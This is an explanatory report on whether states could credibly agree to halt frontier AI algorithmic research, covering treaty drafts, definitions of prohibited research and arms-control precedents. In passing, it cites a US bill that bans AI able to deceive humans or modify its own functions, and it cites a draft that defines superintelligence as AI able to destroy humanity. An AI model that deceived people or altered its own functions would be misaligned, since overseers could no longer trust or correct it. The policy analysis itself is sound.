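# Whether states can commit to forgo frontier AI algorithmic research

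## What algorithmic research is and why a state might be asked to give it up

Algorithmic research in artificial intelligence (AI) is work on the methods that developers use to build, train and run AI models, as distinct from work to increase computing power. It produces, for example, new layouts for neural networks and better filters for training text. Better methods let developers produce a more capable model with the same computers, so some proposals for an international halt to the most advanced AI development would restrict research as well as computer chips.

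One such proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that warns that AI far beyond human ability could cause human extinction. In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted an agreement that would both control chips and restrict research. Scher (2026) explains in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that chip controls alone would not be enough, because AI progress also draws on data and algorithms and could continue through them under a treaty that caps only computing.

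### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. It is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. These numbers start out random, and the network's output is gibberish. In pre-training, the developer has the network predict the next word across an enormous body of text and corrects the parameters slightly after each batch of guesses. In post-training, the network works through conversations, mathematics problems or programming tasks, and the developer's software rewards good attempts. Both stages are part of training, the process that sets the parameters. Running the finished model is called inference and does not change them.

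Computing determines how large a network the developer can train and how many corrections it gets. It is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public data on AI models, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and labels the figure speculative. Data is what the network learns from, and now includes environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model acts and receives a score. Algorithms determine the rest, from the shape of the network to the size of each correction. Up to a point, the three can substitute for each other. A developer short of chips can make up some of the difference with cleaner data or a better training rule.

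### Six kinds of research

Architecture is the layout of the network. Starting in 2017, the field moved from the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer, which compares all the words in a passage with each other at once. Nearly every leading language model since then has been some kind of Transformer.

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into corrections to its parameters. The best known is Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014. For each parameter, Adam keeps running averages of the corrections indicated by recent errors and uses them to set the size of the next change.

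Data methods filter, mix and generate training examples. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it learned from, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to an Epoch AI newsletter essay on software progress.

Reinforcement-learning methods determine how a model learns from scored attempts. The Chinese company DeepSeek devised one called GRPO, in which the model answers the same question several times and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. GRPO does not need the second network that older methods used to estimate how good an attempt was.

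Numerical and distributed-training methods concern how developers do the arithmetic and spread it over many chips. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic for its V3 model in 8-bit numbers where 16 bits had been usual, which saves memory and time. This category also includes work on training one model across many scattered sites. Scher mentions that work as a candidate for prohibition for a separate reason, which is that it would make monitoring large computing sites less useful.

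Inference methods make the finished model run more cheaply or better. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several words ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the same answer arrives sooner.

These kinds of research overlap. Reinforcement learning consists largely of having the model produce answers, so a faster inference method also makes training cheaper. Distillation is a data method that depends on having someone else's model. A state that gave up only "training research" would still be improving its training through the other kinds.

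### Effective compute

Researchers use effective compute to measure the effects of better algorithms and more chips on one scale. It is the compute used in a training run multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, a run of *C* FLOP carried out *t* years after that date counts as *C* × *g*ᵗ.

If better algorithms triple the efficiency of training each year, a model that needed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year ago needs only 10²⁵ today. A year from now, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP will produce a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁵ with the algorithms of a year ago. A fixed ceiling on computing therefore becomes less restrictive over time if algorithmic research continues.

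The formula assumes that a better method multiplies everyone's efficiency by the same factor, whatever the size of the training run. That looks wrong for the methods that have mattered most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper, compared old and new designs by training both at small scale. According to Epoch AI, it found that a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating the same trends to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. That figure is not very reliable, because it lies some five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, but it is plausible that large developers gain more from such a method than small ones do.

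### How fast the methods improve

Published estimates of the yearly gain run from about 2 to about 60, and most of the spread comes from people measuring different things.

The threefold figure mostly describes an earlier period. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, on two standard bodies of text, to estimate how much pre-training computing was needed to reach a given score. The requirement halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The data cover only pre-training and stop before developers began to train models to reason at length, the source of much of the later improvement.

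Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate is higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts models from different years on one capability scale and splits each score into a part explained by training computing and a remainder representing the quality of the methods. The yearly rise in that remainder is equivalent to multiplying training computing by about 6, with a range of 2 to 50 depending on which family of models is used to convert capability into computing.

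Scher's 2025 estimate instead measures how quickly the least computing anyone had used to reach a given level of capability fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across capability levels is a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average is about 60. Epoch AI reports that his overall guess is 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

This last quantity is catch-up progress, or how quickly the computing needed for a capability falls once somebody has demonstrated it. Progress at the frontier is the improvement that better methods bring to the best attainable model when computing stays the same. Catch-up should be faster because followers know the capability is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs. Some also tune their models to the tests, and others shift work from training to inference, which training figures don't include. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026,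 less than six months after GPT-5, comes within two points of it on Epoch AI's capability index with about an eleventh of the estimated training computing.

Comparing pairs of models can also give badly misleading estimates of progress. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the computing. A fivefold improvement each month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year. The more likely explanation for the gap is that Grok 4 used computing inefficiently.

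Under a treaty, the parties would forgo frontier progress. Catch-up progress indicates how soon a laggard or a cheat could reach a level that somebody has already demonstrated, so a negotiator who quotes 60 as the yearly gain from new ideas has the wrong number. The Epoch AI essay estimates about 10 times a year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though its author admits that the guess might change from day to day.

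The price of running models provides another check. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, after adjusting for cheaper hardware, the price of reaching a given score on a test of hard science questions fell by a factor of 3.2 a year for open models (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). This is close to the older pre-training figure and well below the catch-up figure.

None of these figures is a count of discoveries. At ten times a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are recognisably related. Epoch AI suggests that much of the gain may come from better data, and that much may come from a few methods whose benefit grows as training runs get larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports the second explanation. It attributes 72% of the measured gain,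 on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of computing, to the switch from LSTM to Transformer, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and quantity of data.

Both explanations should worry anyone drafting a prohibition. If better data accounted for most of the progress, a ban on algorithmic research in the narrow sense would not cover the main source of improvement. If a few scale-dependent methods accounted for most of it, anyone who added computing power could still benefit from them after research halted, because the methods are already public.

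### Public weights and the remaining edge

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, it took the strongest open model available and looked back for the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The lag is six months under a stricter rule that requires the open model to score higher. The equivalent figure for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, so the open models had not been catching up on this measure.

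Later estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary by skill. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated 4.4 months in September 2026 from data on how long a task a model can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The gap is wider for cyber skills, at 6 to 7 months in October 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put it at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 for earlier open models. The newest figures, from December 2026, are second-hand. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news digest, reports that a tracker by the engineer Sebastian Raschka showed most major open models arriving two to six months after a closed equivalent.

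The true gap may be larger than any of these, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and the closed laboratories do not always release their best work.

Even so, a lag of months changes what a state has to bargain with. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, so a promise to keep that level of capability from spreading has no bargaining value. A leading laboratory still has whatever will make its next model better, and a good part of that may be unpublished methods. Downloading a model does not reveal how it was made. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. On this argument, research is the only thing left that a state could give up and a rival would value.

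The argument is too simple, because some of the edge clearly comes from computing. Ho and colleagues found that growth in computing had contributed more to language models' improvement than better algorithms had. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Laboratories with less computing can invent better methods, copy other people's or distil other people's models. The essay finds that distillation helps most, perhaps reducing the computing needed several-fold, but concludes that all three together probably don't make up for a tenfold shortage. Better-funded laboratories can also run more experiments, which take up most of a laboratory's computing, and they have produced many of the notable inventions.

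Private data and training environments account for another part. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments, according to Epoch AI. In his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects open models to stay close behind in coding, where public code is plentiful and a program can check answers automatically. He makes that forecast only for coding, and a laboratory with good data of its own in other fields would keep its advantage there even if every algorithm were publicly known.

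A secret method may not stay secret for long. OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* notes that DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Researchers change employers and talk to each other, and knowing that a method works makes it much easier for others to rediscover it.

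So the remaining edge is only partly algorithmic. A state that stopped this research would lose a flow of new methods, each worth a lead of some months, but would keep its chips and data. The sacrifice is therefore smaller for a country with plenty of computing power than for one with little. Epoch AI points out that a poorer laboratory can copy, distill or invent, and that only invention could take it past the leaders, since the other two mainly help it catch up. A ban on research would close that route without narrowing the gap in chips, and governments with fewer chips can be expected to raise this objection.

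Because rediscovery is rapid, if one party breaks the agreement and its method leaks, everyone may have the method within a year, including states that kept their word. But R1 followed o1, and the AlphaFold team knew from the start that the problem had a solution. If nobody goes first, there is less to rediscover, and the high catch-up rates of recent years, which depended on copying from a moving frontier, would probably fall. How far they would fall is unknown, because nobody has tried it.

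Whether a government could credibly promise to forgo algorithmic research depends on three questions. The first is whether anyone can define the research, since a data filter or a faster way of running a model may improve the next frontier model as much as a new architecture would. The second is whether other governments can check compliance, since the banned work may be just an idea and a modest experiment. The third is whether the rules can coexist with free inquiry, since the field's methods have for years come from universities and open publication as well as company laboratories.

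## Writing the definition of prohibited research

The commitment must describe the prohibited research clearly enough that a laboratory can tell, before starting a project, whether it is allowed. Five obvious ways to define the research are by its purpose, the technique it concerns, its expected effect on model capabilities, the resources it uses, or a list that a technical body keeps up to date. The drafts published since 2023 combine these methods in different proportions.

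### Five ways to draw the line

A definition by purpose prohibits research when the people doing it want to build a forbidden kind of AI, usually artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. This covers a company that has announced ASI as its goal, as several have, but not people who find the same method while working on something else. The researchers who introduced the Transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translation, and they would have passed a purpose test easily. A court or an investigator would also have to establish what people intended, and a state that meant to cheat would write innocent-looking research plans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this with a draft agreement that presumes any AI development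 is aimed at ASI if it breaks the agreement's computing limits without authorisation. That helps with big unauthorised training runs, but not with a modest experiment that stays under the limits.

A definition by technique lists research subjects, such as optimisers or training across scattered sites. It is the easiest kind to apply, since a competent reader can usually tell from a summary what a paper is about. But it also covers a student's thesis on optimisers for tiny networks, and it goes out of date quickly. For example, AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that was among the most advanced AI systems of 2016, does not fit neatly into today's division between pre-training, post-training and inference. This example comes from a footnote to *Article VIII*, the research clause of a treaty draft that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

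Defining prohibited research by its expected effect comes closest to the purpose of a treaty. A clause against research that would make models more capable, or cheaper to train, also covers techniques nobody has thought of yet. But somebody has to judge the effect before the experiment is run, and the people best able to do that are mostly the researchers who want to run it.

A definition based on resources replaces this judgement with a measurement. It covers large training runs but not ideas or small experiments, and it still needs careful wording. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now do most of their training in 16 or 8 bits, so on a literal reading much of it would not count towards the limit. Scher and colleagues close this gap by counting every operation regardless of format, or its 16-bit equivalent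 if that is larger.

The fifth approach is a list of either forbidden or permitted research methods. A list of forbidden methods always lags behind the field because a method has to exist before anyone can add it, while a list of permitted methods prohibits every new method as soon as it appears, including harmless ones. Either kind of list leaves the decision about what to prohibit to a committee of experts and whoever appoints them.

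### Texts that ban systems

Miotti, who wrote his draft at the AI company Conjecture, includes a serviceable definition of algorithmic research. Article I defines an "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in algorithms, methodologies, architectures or techniques that either reduces the computing, data, time or cost needed to develop advanced AI, or improves what AI can do. That would cover all six kinds of research described earlier, but none of the draft's substantive articles uses the term.

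The draft's prohibitions apply to AI systems. Article II bans AI above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP and requires regulation of AI between a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP and that limit. It also bans AI that reaches human level across a wide variety of intellectual tasks, regardless of how little computing went into it. The draft addresses better algorithms only through Article III, under which the parties meet at least once a year to review the upper threshold, on the understanding that dangerous AI will need less computing over time.

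This avoids having to define research or judge ideas, but the ceiling has to keep falling. If methods triple in efficiency every year, a ceiling that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP must fall to 10²¹, the draft's lower threshold, in a little over six years to hold the best permitted model at the same capability. If efficiency grows tenfold every year, the ceiling must fall that far in three years. Each reduction would require a new negotiation and would make more ordinary users of AI subject to controls.

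The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, also focuses on systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, the bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has written safety rules.

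Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence changed between the first announcement and the later press release. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from the first announcement, included AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as AI that someone could easily modify to do so. The later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A system that only equalled a person at most things would meet the first definition but not the second. Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity.

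The press release sets out five measures: the ban, the pause, a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, penalties, and a policy of seeking international agreements. None of them specifically restricts people's research into better algorithms. The full text may contain such a restriction, since a press release can leave clauses out, and the pause itself could cover this research if "development" includes experiments on methods. The closest provision concerns what AI systems can do. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", among them the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to modify their own functions. Casar says in the press release that the bill would halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans.

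Firms would also have to submit plans to the new department before development and get its approval before public deployment. These plans might describe new methods, so the department could end up reviewing algorithms even without a clause giving it that role. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

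### Texts that ban research

Scher and colleagues propose restricting research so that the limit on unmonitored computing doesn't have to keep falling. Their draft lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, that allowance would have to shrink to a single chip within about two and a half years, and after that inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers. They doubt that monitoring consumer machines is possible and think it would be wrong in any case. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

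Their research clause is also an Article VIII and has mostly the same structure as the one in the book's treaty, but small differences in wording can greatly change its effect.

The definition in the book's treaty starts with improvements to the methods used to create frontier models that would increase capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It sets no minimum size for these improvements, so a change that saved 2% of the electricity in a training run would qualify. Scher and colleagues cover only improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI that would "significantly" increase capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computing it requires.

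The higher bar spares a lot of minor engineering, but it also lets small advances accumulate. Suppose a typical paper cuts the computing needed for training by 5%. No reasonable official would call that dramatic, but 22 such savings, if they combine, reduce the requirement to less than a third, which on the older estimates is a full year of progress. This slow accumulation is the first danger Scher and colleagues mention when they explain why research must stop. Much of it would fall outside their clause unless officials judged papers together instead of one at a time, which the clause does not require.

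The second category is distributed training. The book's treaty covers all of it, along with any training method optimised for consumer hardware. Scher and colleagues cover distributed training only where it would allow ASI development outside monitored facilities, but they also cover methods designed specifically to evade the computing thresholds.

The two texts differ most over AI that does not use machine learning. The book's treaty restricts research into any paradigm other than machine learning. Read literally, this includes systems built from hand-written logical rules, which have existed since the 1950s and can run on an office computer. Scher and colleagues restrict work in other paradigms only if it would materially advance toward ASI. But they argue that if a treaty prohibited only machine learning, researchers might develop an approach that fell outside the definition and make rapid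 progress with it. Their notes mention brain-inspired AI, fast genetic algorithms and rule-based AI as fields that the agreement might eventually have to restrict.

Both texts also restrict the design of better AI chips and advances in making them.

Finally, Scher and colleagues exempt research on specific applications, which the book's treaty does not. Their examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics for particular tasks. The exemption holds only if the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities, so it helps researchers least when they would most want it. Another of their examples, "scientific discovery", is surprisingly broad. It could describe a narrow model that predicts crystal structures, or a general system that reads papers, forms hypotheses and plans experiments in any field. The general system is close to what the agreement is meant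 to prevent.

Article II of Scher and colleagues' draft defines the "methods used to create frontier models" broadly, to include architectures, optimisers, data curation and generation, ways of splitting work between chips, and training algorithms. It leaves out methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, and gives prompting (the wording of a user's instructions to a model) as its example. Scaffolding would presumably be left out too. Miotti's draft, by contrast, cites new prompting techniques as one reason why dangerous AI will need less computing over time.

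The omission is defensible on practical grounds, since anyone can experiment with prompts and a ban would affect millions of ordinary users. But it is hard to reconcile with the notes to Article VIII, where Scher and colleagues write that the prohibition must cover all research that might increase AI capabilities, including advances in the algorithms used for inference. The article mentions only training methods. A laboratory working on faster or cleverer inference could therefore cite the article to argue that its research is allowed, even if an inspector cited the notes to argue that it is prohibited.

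### Tiers, lists and vetoes

Both texts define restricted research but not prohibited research, and leave an official body to sort restricted research into two tiers. Controlled research may continue, but each state must monitor it and make it available for review. Prohibited research must stop, and the ban extends to funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing it. The ban is this broad partly to cover work that spans borders, for example when a company in one country employs someone in a second who operates chips in a third. Neither text contains a rule for deciding which tier a project belongs in, although that decision could determine whether a laboratory has to file a report or close.

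In Scher and colleagues' version, the Research Controls division of a new Coalition Technical Body sorts the research. Every member state sends a representative to the division, which also answers researchers' questions about the boundaries and can move them. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, oversees the technical body. The Council acts on its own initiative only by consensus, but either member can veto the technical body's decisions.

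Research may move faster than two rivals can negotiate, so the draft lets the technical body's Director-General act alone when delay would create a security risk. The Director-General can immediately change the computing thresholds, the size of chip cluster that must be monitored, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and each member can again veto that approval.

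Suppose an American company finds a promising training method that falls outside every category the division has defined so far. The Director-General can prohibit it the same day, but the prohibition lapses after thirty days unless Washington and Beijing both agree to keep it, and by then Washington may want to use the method. The thirty days give Beijing notice and time to start objecting, but they do little to stop a state that has found an advantage.

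The ordinary procedure also has a gap. Article VIII requires all changes to the research categories to go through Article III, but Article III lets the technical body propose changes needed to implement Articles IV to VII, IX and X, and omits Article VIII. This looks like a drafting error, but a lawyer for a reluctant state could use it to challenge a change to the categories.

The second instrument is the approved-methods list, which Scher and colleagues call the AI Technique Whitelist. It governs training runs, not research itself. Below 10²² FLOP, about a week of training on 16 H100s at full speed, anyone may train a model by any method without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must report the run in advance and use only listed techniques, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run. The draft bans training above 10²⁴, and the ceiling for further training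 of models that existed before the agreement is 10²³. The technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the ceiling.

The list has an advantage over Article VIII because a reviewer can check whether a method is listed without having to predict what it will do. Anyone who wants to use a new method has to justify it, and an unlisted method in a declared run is evidence that somebody has been doing restricted research.

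If the two governments deadlock, an emergency extension of the research boundary lapses and the research it covered becomes legal, but a new training method stays off the list and large runs cannot use it. The rule for the list favours caution, except when a method already on it turns out to be more dangerous than people thought, because either government could veto its removal. The emergency clause does not mention the list, so the Director-General would have to cut the computing thresholds, which would affect every developer in the band, including those who had never used the method.

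How specific the list's entries are may matter more than anything in Article VIII. If one entry is "attention", the operation by which a Transformer compares words with each other, then many future variants of it are already legal. If the entries name exact algorithms, developers will need permission for changes that their engineers now make several times a week. Scher and colleagues leave the entries to the technical body, but they let it approve a set of small modifications in advance for each training run, which suggests that they expect fairly specific entries.

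### Eight borderline projects

Nobody has yet applied either research clause to a real case. The table applies the plainest reading of each clause to eight invented projects. "Restricted" means the officials would still have to choose whether to monitor the work or stop it.

| Project | *Article VIII* of the book's treaty | Scher and colleagues' Article VIII |
|---|---|---|
| A faster attention method that gives identical results | Restricted, since it makes AI cheaper to develop and use | Depends on whether the saving is "dramatic" |
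| A medical imaging model trained with existing methods | Free, since it improves no frontier method | Free as a specific application |
| Interpretability work that suggests a better architecture | The study is free; work on the architecture is restricted | The same, if the expected gain is significant |
| A new scaffold that lets copies of a model divide up a task | Unclear; depends on that treaty's separate definition of frontier methods | Probably free, since no parameters change, though the notes point the other way |
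| A better filter for general training text | Restricted, if frontier methods include data work | Restricted if the expected gain is significant |
| A way for hospitals to train one diagnostic model together without pooling patients' records | Restricted as distributed training | Free, unless the method would also help to build ASI outside monitored sites |
| A rule-based program that plans railway timetables | Restricted on a literal reading, if it involves new research into a paradigm other than machine learning | Free as a specific application |
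| An optimiser devised for weather forecasting that also trains language models faster | Restricted | Unclear, since the purpose is specific and the effect is general |

The broader text gives an answer in most rows, but its answers for the hospitals and the railway are hard to defend. The narrower text gets those two right, but its outcome in the first and last rows depends on an official's opinion of how large an improvement is, or of how far a method will apply beyond its original use.

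The third row is the most uncomfortable case. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, is part of the safety research that a halt is supposed to leave time for. Scher and colleagues suggest that the restrictions might end once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems of this kind. But people who understand why a network works often see how to make it work better, so an interpretability researcher could make a prohibited discovery while doing lawful work.

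The draft provides for accidental discoveries by requiring each state to set up a secure channel through which researchers can report them and have them contained. The reports then go to the Research Controls division, where every member state has a representative, and the technical body must pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments. An accidental breakthrough would therefore quickly reach the two governments best equipped to use it. A treaty could limit these reports to the fact that a discovery had occurred, but then the division could not tell whether the discovery mattered.

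Under the narrower text, a state could halt all work on training and still assign its best engineers to scaffolding, the software around existing models. Whether that gap is tolerable depends on how much more capability can be gained from models that are already trained. Leaving prompting out of the definition rests on a guess that the amount is not too large.

### Prediction and vagueness

Critics of a definition by effect can cite Scher and colleagues, who explain in their notes that they would prefer to limit training by what the resulting model can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training, so they count FLOP instead. Article VIII requires officials to predict what a research project will contribute to models that other people may train later, which is harder. Small trials are a poor guide because a method's advantage can grow with the size of the training run,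 as the Transformer's did.

Scher and colleagues propose setting the limits low because nobody knows where the danger starts. To catch mistakes, the technical body would evaluate models trained in the monitored band and lower the thresholds if they became more capable for the same amount of computing. This is a reasonable plan for gradual progress but a weaker one for sudden advances, and they acknowledge that a major innovation might arrive with little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the computing required by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress. By the time an evaluator noticed a similar advance, people would already know the method, and lowering the thresholds could not undo that.

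This objection applies much less to the approved-methods list, because the list treats all unlisted methods alike. But the list does not apply below 10²² FLOP, and many methods are first tested in smaller experiments. Only Article VIII covers those experiments, and applying it depends on a forecast.

The other common complaint is that vague terms invite abuse, and the draft has many. Research falls under the agreement if it would "materially" advance toward ASI, which the draft defines as AI with sufficiently superhuman cognitive performance to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An official has to estimate how much a project would contribute towards something that has never existed. A government could exploit this vagueness to shut down a laboratory it disliked and leave a favoured one alone. It could also silence a lecturer, since teaching prohibited research is forbidden. Being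 able to request a ruling on where the boundary lies does protect researchers, but Article VIII sets no deadline for the reply and gives them no right of appeal.

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse parts of the agreement. Their main reply is that power would become far more concentrated without a halt than it could under a research regulator. They expect that a private company would otherwise build ASI with little public oversight, and that between one and ten people would control it. This reply will probably convince readers who share that forecast, but those who doubt that ASI is near will see a certain intrusion traded for a speculative one. The reply also doesn't make the definition less vague. For that they suggest safeguards, including control by several states, transparency and narrowly drawn powers, though the critics say the powers are not narrowly drawn.

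The two complaints call for opposite changes. A drafter who distrusts predictions will widen the category and end up with something like the book's treaty and its restricted timetables. One who fears abuse will narrow it with words like "significantly", each of which requires an official to make another prediction. Numerical limits and lists avoid some of these problems. Neither research clause contains worked examples, but publishing some might also help, with a ruling and a reason for each, as tax authorities do.

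Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is incomplete. They call their numbers best guesses, say that their definition of AI is possibly too broad because it might include spellcheckers, and leave much of the detail to annexes to be negotiated later. They cite the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent, because each country settled the details of its inspections separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency. States could sign that treaty before they knew exactly how the inspectors would work, but a government seems less likely to sign this one before it knows which of its laboratories would have to close.

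## Choosing the stage at which a prohibition begins

Even with a good definition of the research, a drafter must decide how far a project may go before it violates the treaty. A weapon usually starts as an idea and passes through laboratory work, a prototype, tests and production before an army can deploy it. The verbs in a treaty's main article determine where lawful work ends. Negotiators have drawn this line for germ weapons, missile defences and nuclear bombs, but not always at the same stage.

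### Biological weapons: development without research

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Under Article I, each party undertakes never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins that have no peaceful justification, but research is not among the listed activities.

The first draft did include research. Britain tabled it in Geneva on 10 July 1969, and CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), part of a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, reprints the text. Parties would have promised not to produce or acquire such agents, or to "conduct, assist or permit research aimed at production" of them. The draft therefore defined prohibited research by its purpose, so a laboratory could have grown plague bacteria to test a vaccine but not to find the best strain for a bomb.

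The research clause disappeared in March 1971, when the Soviet Union and its allies submitted their own draft, which became the basis of the treaty. The Soviet draft added the word "develop", which Britain's list of prohibitions had lacked. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *CB Disarmament Negotiations, 1920-1970* (1971), published while the talks were still going on, reports that Britain said it regretted the omission of research, but gives no reason for the change.

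Sweden may have supplied a reason for exempting research a year earlier. It went through the stages of a weapons programme and concluded that research would have to be exempt from both prohibition and compulsory verification, while development could be banned outright, including the writing of manuals and the training of troops. The convention drew roughly the same line. But difficulty of checking can't be the whole explanation, because the convention bans the later stages without inspections and could have banned research in the same way.

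Governments knew this when they signed. The British minister George Thomson told Parliament that inspection of biological sites would have to be too intrusive for many states to accept, according to *Geneva Disarmament Committee Draft Treaty* in Hansard, the official record of debates. Canada thought routine verification was technically futile. The United States said it did not need inspections because germ weapons had no value as a deterrent and took days to work, so a country could give them up even if another kept them. SIPRI criticized the powers for calling verification a grave obstacle to banning chemical weapons, but putting the same problem aside for biological weapons, which their armies valued less.

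The convention is still in force, with 183 parties in January 2021 and a few more since, but it has no verification system. Years of talks on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Dando and Whitby (2025) see little prospect of strengthening the convention quickly now, and think that an effective one will probably need declarations, visits and inspections like those of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

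### The general-purpose criterion and defensive work

The convention prohibits agents and toxins whose type and quantity have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", rather than listing forbidden germs. Lawyers call this a general-purpose criterion: everything in the category is forbidden except what a permitted purpose justifies. The international lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2021), describes it as a test of type, quantity and purpose. The criterion doesn't go out of date, because it automatically covers newly engineered germs.

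The negotiators argued over the wording of the exception. Britain's first version required an "independent peaceful justification", which Britain reworded within weeks to make clear that states could go on developing vaccines against an attack. The Netherlands then proposed to exempt only agents needed for prophylaxis or protection, but Britain refused because that would have excluded other legitimate uses. CBW Events' *August 2025 selections* (2025) records that the word "independent" had been dropped by August 1970. The final text added "protective".

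That word is the source of the dispute over defensive research. A laboratory needs the germ to test a vaccine or a gas mask, and it may want to make a new germ to prepare a defence against it. Britain said in 1969 that its draft would allow defences against biological attack, but according to SIPRI it did not make clear whether a state could develop new warfare agents on that justification. The United States renounced biological weapons in the same year but kept defensive research and development, according to the ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention*. Tuzmukhamedov reads the convention as not banning such work, whether or not it counts as peaceful.

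In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without a fuse and filled with harmless material, to learn how well it would spread disease. American officials justified even this work as defensive. Critics replied that a separate paragraph of the convention bans weapons and delivery devices designed for hostile use, and that this paragraph contains no exception for protection. Since 1986 the parties have exchanged information about their laboratories and defence programmes to reduce such suspicions, but the exchange is not legally binding.

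The criterion used for biological weapons would work badly for AI. It relies heavily on quantity, since a few grams of anthrax suggest a vaccine laboratory and a tonne suggests an arsenal, but an algorithm has no quantity. Almost any improvement in training also has a peaceful justification, because it would make a hospital's model cheaper as well as a military one, so a state could defend nearly all of its research under the same wording.

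### Missile defence: the first field test

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's long-range missiles. As later amended, it allowed each side one site with 100 launchers. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, neither side could develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Each side checked the other's compliance with its own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, which treaties call national technical means, but could not send inspectors into the other's laboratories.

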